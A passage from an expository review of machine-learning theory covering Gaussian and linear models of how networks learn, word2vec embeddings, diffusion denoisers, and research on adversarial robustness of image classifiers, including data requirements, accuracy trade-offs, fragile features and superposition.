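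The later stages are also harder to interpret. A Gaussian distribution has a mean and covariance but no higher-order structure. No distribution has structure up to third order and none beyond it, so no clone can add only third-order structure to the Gaussian one. The GAN and cifar5m clones probably differ from each other at third order, yet networks trained on them performed equally well on real images for a long time. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that the networks used only some of the higher-order statistics.

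### Changing the statistics of the test images

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones throughout training. In one test, they altered the images of one class so that their mean and covariance matched those of another class. They made the smallest change that achieved this, so an altered aeroplane kept much of its original shape. A network that relies on means and covariances should still assign it to the other class.

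At some point in training, every network tested assigned images to the new class at well above the 10% chance rate. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the share of images assigned to the new class peaked at over 40% after about 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the share was often below chance.

Another test replaced the images with Gaussian noise that matched each class's mean and covariance. On most datasets, accuracy on this noise rose and then fell during training. Accuracy on images that kept only the distribution of each pixel peaked earlier and at a lower level. On some datasets, networks early in training classified these images more accurately than real ones.

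These effects peaked much later than step 50, but the two experiments measure different things. A network can still be sensitive to means and covariances after it has begun to use other information. Belrose and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so their step counts are not directly comparable with those of Refinetti and colleagues.

### Word frequencies in language models

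Belrose and colleagues prove that the frequencies of short token sequences play the role of the mean and covariance for text, which has no obvious equivalent. Each position in a text can be represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token there. The mean of this representation is the frequency of each token. The product of two entries is 1 only when two particular tokens appear at two particular positions, so its average is the frequency of that pair. Longer sequences correspond to higher-order statistics in the same way.

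Belrose and colleagues ran a version of the Gaussian test on text. They generated some sequences that match only the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams) in the training data, and others that match the frequencies of adjacent pairs (bigrams). They then tested Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at many stages of training. The models reached their first low point in loss on unigram text before bigram text. Both low points came within roughly the first 64 to 256 steps, and loss then rose until about step 1,000.

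Loss later fell again, which did not happen in the image networks. By then, the larger models could learn from earlier text in the same sequence, an ability called "in-context learning". After step 8,000, the 12-billion-parameter model began to have lower loss on bigram text at later positions in a sequence than at earlier ones, as if it was inferring the artificial statistics from the preceding text. Low loss on bigram text therefore has different causes early and late in training, and only the early cause fits the simple account.

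Other studies support the early part of the pattern. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews evidence that, especially early in training, the frequencies of short sequences correlate strongly with the predictions of transformers and recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. It also describes work that found units and circuits for particular short sequences in trained transformers, with more of these units in larger models. Models seem to keep much of what they learn early and build on it.

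### Directions in word embeddings

The equations for deep linear networks almost completely describe word2vec, a practical language algorithm from 2013. Word2vec gives each word a vector, called an embedding, and trains the vectors so that words that occur near each other have large inner products. Relations between words often appear as directions in the embedding space. For example, king − man + woman is close to queen, although the training objective has no term for such relations.

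Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replace word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors. With a suitable weighting of word pairs, training then amounts to finding vectors whose inner products match

M = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1),

where r is how often two words occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. M is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance, and −2 for words that never do.

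If training starts from very small random vectors, the vectors spread out along the eigenvectors of M one at a time. The variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network, and its growth from an initial value v₀ takes about (1/λ) ln(λ/v₀). The data need not be whitened. Anyone with the word counts can calculate the final embeddings, up to a rotation, without training.

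Karkada and colleagues checked this on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The first three directions roughly matched biography, government and geography, both in their model and in word2vec. The table shows how often each method completed a standard set of analogies correctly:

| Method | Analogies completed |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training with the approximate loss | 65.1% |
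| Direct calculation from M | 66.3% |
| Direct calculation from ln r, with negative values set to 0 | 50.6% |
| Direct calculation from ln r | 8.4% |

The last row is striking because inner products equal to ln r would minimize word2vec's own loss if the vectors had enough dimensions. In practice they never do, and ln r is so negative for pairs that rarely occur together that a direct fit wastes most of its capacity on them. A theory of what word2vec learns therefore has to include how it trains as well as the best possible solution.

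The theory also helps explain analogies. Karkada and colleagues found that a relation such as past versus present tense lies mostly along a few of the leading eigenvectors, and that the other eigenvectors mainly add noise. As training adds more directions, the relation becomes clearer at first and then less clear. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where each word is a combination of d yes-or-no attributes. Analogies in this model are nearly perfect when the attributes have weak and similar effects on which words occur together and the embedding has at most d + 1 dimensions. Any further dimensions encode products of attributes.

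Word2vec is an unusually favourable case for linear theory because it is a two-layer linear network. Each word also has its own input, so a linear map can assign each word any vector, but that vector cannot change with context. "Bank" has the same embedding next to "river" as next to "loan", whereas a transformer can represent the two uses differently.

### Gaussian denoising in image generators

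A Gaussian formula describes part of the behaviour of diffusion models well, even though the models are highly nonlinear. They generate images by gradually removing noise, and they learn to recover a clean image from one with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If images were Gaussian with mean μ, the best denoiser would be linear. Along a principal direction with variance λ, it would keep a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the noisy image's deviation from μ. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) compares this denoiser to ridge regression, with σ² in place of the penalty.

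| Variance λ | Kept at σ = 10 | Kept at σ = 1 | Kept at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

High-variance directions therefore appear first as the noise falls. In photographs, these describe the background, overall colours and layout, while edges and textures have much less variance. The formula explains why diffusion models usually determine the layout of an image before its details.

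Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, compared the Gaussian formula with trained models of small photographs, human faces and animal faces. They measured the score, which is the denoiser's correction to the noisy image, divided by σ². Generation started at a noise level of σ = 80, and the formula accounted for more than 99% of the learned score at levels above σ = 1.08. This figure overstates the formula's success, because at high noise most of the correction points back towards the average image, whatever the covariance.

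Wang and Vastola ran a more convincing test on whole images. They used the formula to skip the first part of the generation process and let the network do the rest. For CIFAR-10, this reduced network evaluations from 35 to 25, and the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image error, fell from 1.96 to 1.93. For human faces, cutting evaluations from 79 to 67 raised the error from 2.46 to 2.56. The linear formula can thus replace part of the network's computation with little loss of image quality.

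The formula fails at low noise. Images generated from it alone have roughly the right colours and layout but lack realistic edges and textures. A mixture of many Gaussians, each fitted to a cluster of similar training images, matches the network more closely. For CIFAR-10 at the smallest noise levels, the match improved up to about 100 clusters and got worse with more. With one cluster per training image, the denoiser could only reproduce its training data, so a network that differs from this denoiser can generate new images.

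The Gaussian solution also appears early in training. At moderate and low noise, the network's score first moved towards the Gaussian score and later away from it. On handwritten digits, the network's score first approached that of a single Gaussian, then those of mixtures of two and five Gaussians. This matches the order that Refinetti and colleagues found in classifiers, although a diffusion model has no labels to predict.

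### Three-bit parity

A simple task shows what means and covariances can miss. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be their product, y = x₁x₂x₃. The positive class contains four inputs:

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

Each coordinate is 1 in two of the positive class's four inputs and −1 in the other two, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Any two coordinates agree in two inputs and disagree in two, so their covariance is 0. The same is true of the negative class. The Gaussian surrogate for each class is therefore the same standard Gaussian, and no classifier can do better than 50% on the surrogate data.

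A network with three ReLU hidden units can classify every real input correctly. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and write [z]₊ for max(z, 0). The function

f = [s + 3]₊ − 2[s + 1]₊ + 2[s − 1]₊ − 1

equals −1, 1, −1 and 1 when s is −3, −1, 1 and 3, which is the correct label each time. The formula shows that suitable weights exist, though not that training will always find them.

A deep linear network learns nothing here. No input correlates with the label, so every mode has strength zero. Extra layers do not help because, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes, such a network can represent only linear maps. A linear classifier can still get six of the eight inputs right by answering with the opposite sign to s, but minimizing squared or logistic loss does not produce it, since weights of zero minimize both.

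The Gaussian assumption and the linear learner fail on different tasks. With two ±1 bits and the label x₁x₂, the bits agree in one class and disagree in the other. Their covariance is therefore +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and Gaussian surrogates preserve this difference, but a linear classifier still gets at most three of the four inputs right. A model that is linear only in its parameters can solve this task if x₁x₂ is among its fixed features, and the three-bit task if x₁x₂x₃ is, but someone has to supply the product, whereas a neural network can learn it.

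Linear models work much better on photographs and text than on parity, because simple statistics carry information about the content of photographs and text. This is why linear models could predict the order in which some networks learn, the main directions in word embeddings and the early layout of generated images. All of these come from adding up separate contributions from the inputs. A linear model cannot express a feature that depends on how inputs combine, such as the effect of "not" on the word after it. It also cannot express in-context learning, because in a model that is linear in its tokens, each token contributes the same amount regardless of the rest of the text.

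## Does robustness to adversarial examples require more data?

The test errors in earlier sections are averages over unaltered inputs. A network can do well on these and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Schmidt and colleagues used a Gaussian model to argue that networks are vulnerable partly because robustness takes more training data than ordinary accuracy does.

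### Attacks and defences

Most studies let the attacker change each pixel by at most some amount ε. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the worst change within the limit. Computing it exactly is impractical for most networks, so researchers attack the network and count the images it still gets right. The result can be too high, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. Most recent figures come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench collects them.

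The main defence is adversarial training, which looks for weights θ that minimize

E[max loss(θ, x + δ, y)],

where the maximum is over all changes δ within the limit. At each training step, an attack adjusts the pixels over several gradient steps to raise the loss. The training algorithm then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

### Accurate from one example, robust from many

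Schmidt and colleagues use the two-cloud mixture x = yμ + σz from the first section. They set ‖μ‖ = √d, so a typical coordinate of μ has size 1, and let the noise σ grow as d^(1/4). They prove that one labelled example is then enough for 99% accuracy, but robustness takes on the order of ε²√d examples unless ε is very small. Averaging that many examples gives a robust linear classifier, and no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d/log d.

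The accuracy formula from the first section shows where the extra cost comes from. The best attack on a linear classifier moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so

robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖)).

Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of μ is 1, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5. The attacker can then move each coordinate by only a twelfth of the noise's standard deviation. A classifier that averages yᵢxᵢ over its training examples has roughly these accuracies:

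| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A single example gives a coordinate's weight the right sign only 57% of the time. Over 10,000 coordinates, this is enough to point w roughly towards μ, and the random noise in a new input mostly cancels out. The attacker's changes add up, because the attacker uses the sign of each weight to choose a change that moves the output towards the wrong label. This works even for weights that are pure estimation error.

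With few examples, a typical weight has size about σ/√n, so the attack lowers the classifier's score by roughly εdσ/√n, while the signal w·μ is about d. The signal is larger than this reduction only if n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. With a million coordinates and σ = 19, one example still gives 99.7% standard accuracy, but the number of examples needed for robust accuracy above 50% rises from 7 to 69.

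The proof treats μ as a random vector with standard Gaussian coordinates so that it covers every learning algorithm. After n examples, the best estimate of μ has coordinates of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is much less than σ². If all the coordinates are below ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The logarithm appears because the largest of the d coordinates has to be below ε. The attack uses the same shift for every input in a class and does not depend on the classifier, so the model also reproduces the known fact that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

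How much more data robustness requires depends heavily on ‖μ‖ and the strength of the attack. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) shows that, for Gaussian mixtures in general, a classifier's excess error over the best achievable falls as d/n with or without an attacker. If σ = 1 and the attacker can move an input by a total distance ε, the attack multiplies this excess by roughly exp(ε‖μ‖ − ε²/2), so reaching a given excess takes that many times as much data. For ‖μ‖ = 3, the factor is 2.4 at ε = 0.3 and 29 at ε = 1.5. For ‖μ‖ = 6 and ε = 3, it is about 730,000.

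### A binary model with a different answer

Schmidt and colleagues also study data whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite typical patterns, and each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.083, one training example again gives 99.7% standard accuracy.

Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, and even one that uses the exact pattern does no better than guessing once ε reaches 2τ, or 0.17. But adding a simple nonlinear step, rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying, erases every change smaller than 1, so one example gives 99.7% robust accuracy as well.

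Within each class, each coordinate in the binary model has mean 2τ or −2τ and variance 1 − 4τ². Dividing Gaussian data with the same means and variances by 2τ gives the Gaussian model above, with σ of about 6. This Gaussian surrogate gives the right standard accuracy but does not show that thresholding makes robustness possible with little extra data. Thresholding works because binary data has a gap between its two values, which the surrogate lacks. We therefore cannot determine how much data robustness requires from means and covariances alone.

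### Experiments on images

The binary model led Schmidt and colleagues to predict that thresholding would help on MNIST digits, where nearly all pixels are black or white, but not on the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. To test this, they replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholds and left the rest of the architecture and the training algorithm unchanged. On MNIST, the network then needed far fewer examples to become robust, and its robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 was close to the best then known. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

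Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network that classified almost all of its training images correctly, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. This gap between training and test robustness supports the view that the training set was too small, at least for that method.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This is weaker evidence for the Gaussian mechanism, because any harder task would need more examples. They also point out that real images may have much less noise than their model, or that a learner with suitable prior knowledge could do without the extra data.

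### Unlabelled and generated images

If robustness requires more data, some of that data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that in the same Gaussian model, one labelled example and on the order of d unlabelled ones are enough for robustness up to ε = ½. As in the first section's example, the unlabelled points are enough to find the line through the two class means. The labelled example then shows which end belongs to which class.

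Unlabeled data may also help robustness when the data are not Gaussian. A classifier's robust error is at most its standard error plus the probability that an attack changes its prediction, and that probability can be estimated without labels.

Carmon and colleagues trained a network with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, and it has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on CIFAR-10 according to RobustBench. A year earlier, the figure was 47%, although the training methods and attacks also differed. Later methods used tens of millions of images from diffusion models, and the best reached 71.07%.

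The Gaussian theorem does not explain the success of generated images. Its lower bound covers every algorithm that starts from n examples, including one that fits a generator to them and trains on the output, so generated data cannot get around the limit in the Gaussian model. Yet the diffusion models were trained on CIFAR-10, and their images still improved robustness. Either earlier methods had not extracted all the useful information from the original photographs, or the diffusion models' design must have added useful assumptions about images. In both cases, it was possible to exceed the robustness of those earlier methods without more original photographs.

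### Scaling up, and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far more data and larger networks could go. They carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, mostly with generated images, and fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. B and E depend on the quality of the images. The fitted formula also predicted the losses of runs on two sets of generated images that they had left out of the fit. They used the formulas to choose the size of a new network and trained it on 500 million samples. Its robust accuracy was 73.71%, then a record.

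The formulas imply that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, whereas their best network took a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong by a large factor, but scaling alone would be practical only if the estimate were many orders of magnitude too high.

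Some of the remaining error may come from invalid test images. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the network. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. Only three people were tested, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people. Still, 100% accuracy should not be the target on a test that includes such images.

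The Gaussian model correctly predicted that more data would help, but it gives little indication of how much. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 numbers, so ε²√d is only 3.5 at ε = ¼, the largest value that the theorem for averaging covers. The theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant, and nobody knows which ε and σ correspond to real photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10,000 times as many training samples as CIFAR-10 has training images, and attacks still fooled their network on 26% of the test set.

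### Other obstacles

More data can also help for reasons unrelated to averaging weak coordinates. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem in which robust classification takes exponentially more data than ordinary classification. For example, suppose an input has 20 random coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. A 21st coordinate is tiny but always has the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can use the last coordinate alone. An attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the labels of about a million patterns one by one, and each additional random coordinate doubles that number.

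CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 principal directions with the most variance, leaving about 2% of the total variance. An ordinary network trained on the remaining data still reached about 85% test accuracy. A robust network cannot rely on these low-variance directions, because a small change to the image can overwhelm them. They also found that doubling the training data added about 5 percentage points to the robust accuracy they could prove for attacks limited by total distance. Extra computation without extra data helped much less.

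Data mattered less under another definition of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on visibly altered images, such as photographs covered by geometric patterns. Ten times more training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and ten times more parameters with a fall of 13.4 points. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two effects. The attacks also did not search for the worst possible change, so the results are weak evidence about robust accuracy as defined above.

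The latest record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 used no new training data. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a step to Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network that works somewhat like the threshold in the binary model. When an internal feature is close to its average value, the step replaces it with the average, which erases small changes. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. The step also blocks gradients near the average, so part of the gain could come from making the network harder to attack with gradient methods.

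When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 networks under the 8/255 limit in July 2026, that network was still the most robust. It labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to lower standard accuracy.

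## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured this cost on CIFAR-10 by training the same kind of network against attacks of different sizes:

| Largest pixel change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 92.2% | – |
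| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The network with standard training had a robust accuracy of 1% at 2/255 and 0% at 8/255. When training images were scarce, adversarial training could improve standard accuracy, especially on MNIST, but with more images it gave lower standard accuracy than standard training. A shortage of data therefore does not obviously explain the loss of accuracy. Bunzel found in 2026 that robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary networks with the same architecture, and that the size of the gap depends on the dataset.

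### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which the conflict between robustness and accuracy persists even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it has the right sign with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the average to −0.03y, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

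More sophisticated classifiers have the same problem. If the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, any classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%.

The 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature is +1 but whose weak features have mean −0.03. Without an attack, these are the 5% of negative examples whose strong feature is wrong, and with an attack, they are the 95% of positive examples whose strong feature is right. Both groups have the same distribution, so a classifier has to treat them alike. Answering "positive" gains 19 times as much robust accuracy as it loses in standard accuracy, and no other answer gives a higher ratio.

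The conflict also depends on the size of the attack. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, the average still has the right sign 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature alone.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish 5s from 7s in MNIST. Against an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε, a pixel should help only if its correlation with the label, |E[yxᵢ]|, is at least ε. Standard training gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Letting a standard classifier use more of the weakly correlated pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. The weights are better evidence than the reported test accuracies. The adversarially trained classifier is reported to be 70.05% accurate without an attack and 74.65%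 accurate with one, which is impossible because a worst-case attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

The theorem shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but this follows from the chosen distribution. The only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time, so no classifier can exceed 95% in both standard and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. People seem to be both accurate and robust, but Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore.

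### Distances between images of different classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image datasets do not have this conflict. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, which is also how the attacks are limited. Apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, every test image was much further from the training images of other classes than an attack could move it:

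| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance to another class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. One such classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still chooses the right class. These distances change gradually as the image changes, so the classifier is based on a smooth function.

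Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they found that adversarially trained networks were accurate and robust on the CIFAR-10 training images but much less so on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES, a robust training method, raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

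The distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because data from the Tsipras model would pass the same test. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. Robustness to changes of 0.06 requires a separation of only about 0.12. So for any such sample, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, even though the theorem limits every classifier on the full distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution. They expect very similar images of different classes to be rare, but the distances between sampled images cannot establish this.

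### A robust classifier can exist but be impractical to learn

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. Prach and Lampert prove this in a theorem they call "No Free Robustness". For any number of training examples, they construct a family of classification problems with three properties:

- Some classifier has 100% robust accuracy on each problem.
- A simple learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy.
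- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

In the previous section's construction, the label is an arbitrary function of a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and a separate, tiny coordinate also encodes it. Two inputs with different labels always have different patterns, so they differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. The classes are therefore well separated, as Yang and colleagues require, but a learner with a realistic amount of data still cannot be both accurate and robust.

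Real labels are not arbitrary in this way, so the theorem does not show that photographs are this difficult. Prach and Lampert produced a similar situation with CIFAR-10 by keeping only the 16 principal directions with the most variance and those from the 513th onwards. A standard network reached 86% accuracy on these images, but a robust one reached only 35%. However, the directions they removed matter a lot for robustness. On full images, one of their networks had about 62% robust accuracy against attacks limited by total distance.

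### Features that are predictive but fragile

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues propose that real images contain many features like the weak ones in the Tsipras model. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if its average product with the label, E[y f(x)], is positive, and robust if this average stays positive under the worst permitted change to each input. In the example above, an attack of size 0.06 reduces the average from 0.9 to 0.84 for the strong feature and from about 0.03 to about −0.03 for each weak feature, so only the strong feature is robust. Standard training uses both robust and non-robust features because both improve accuracy.

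They tested this by training networks on images with apparently wrong labels. For example, they might change a photograph of a dog slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always used the same new class for a given original class, so every dog might become a cat.

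| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned to call anything that looks like a dog a cat would do worse than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. This network did better than chance, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also predict the class of ordinary photographs.

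The same thing happens in the Tsipras model. If an attacker shifts the weak features by 0.06 towards the opposite class and then switches the label, the weak features agree with the new label and the strong feature usually does not. A classifier that learns from this data to average the weak features is right on 99.87% of unaltered inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, creating images that mainly preserve the features used by an adversarially trained network. A classifier given standard training on these images was substantially robust on ordinary test images. When they used a standard network to create the images instead, the classifier had almost no robustness. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that initially sceptical research groups replicated and extended the findings.

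Fragile features are not the only source of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that did not fool other networks. A new network also could not learn to classify ordinary images from these changes.

### A Gaussian version

Ilyas and colleagues analyse how robust training changes the use of fragile features when two Gaussian classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance. With independent features, the best standard classifier gives each feature a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. A feature with a small mean can thus have a large weight if its variance is even smaller. For attacks below a certain size, limited by total distance, training on worst-case inputs leaves the estimated means unchanged but replaces each variance v with

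v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4),

where c grows with the size of the attack. Robust training therefore treats low-variance features as if they were much noisier than they are.

For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, while another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. With c = 0.1, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137. The accuracies are:

| Training | Weights | No attack | Attack of distance 0.3 |
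|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| Robust | 0.84 and 1.46 | 90.8% | 76.9% |

In this model, a robust classifier is less accurate because the low-variance feature is informative and its class means are close together. But fragile features do not always force a trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution in which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites both fragile features and the Tsipras model as explanations of the trade-off, but only the Tsipras model makes it unavoidable.

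### Adversarial examples from superposition

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with d dimensions can represent more than d features by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and strength aᵢ, then reading out feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The sum is interference from other features. It is usually small because only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that their effects add up. If 100 directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squares of their overlaps with any one direction, including its overlap with itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. An attacker who can change the feature strengths by a fixed total distance can then change the readout √5, or about 2.2, times as much as if the directions did not overlap.

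*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in a toy model based on work by Elhage and colleagues. The model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. When features are more often zero, they interfere less often, so the trained model represents more of them. Models that represented more features were generally more vulnerable to attack, though they became temporarily less vulnerable when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension without changing how often features were active.

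Their evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody had a way to vary superposition directly in a real network and see whether its robustness changed. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to decompose a layer's activity into a small number of active features, on ResNet-18 networks with different levels of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks better, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. In the final stage of the network, a strong attack increased the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351.

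Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use a toy classifier instead. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear layer W compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and a second linear layer reads out a score for each class. To turn class j into class k, the best attack of a given total distance is proportional to

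Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where wⱼ and wₖ are the directions used to read out the two classes. Attacks found by gradient descent closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This alone is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula holds for any linear network of this form. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes a similar point.

The better test removed the superposition by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. The network then gave each class its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. An attack counted only if the class with the most evidence stayed the same.

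The toy model also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, different training runs arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between inputs made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final classification. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the final class directions cannot be the whole explanation. Interference in earlier layers could still contribute.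 Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary.

### Which observations would separate the two explanations?

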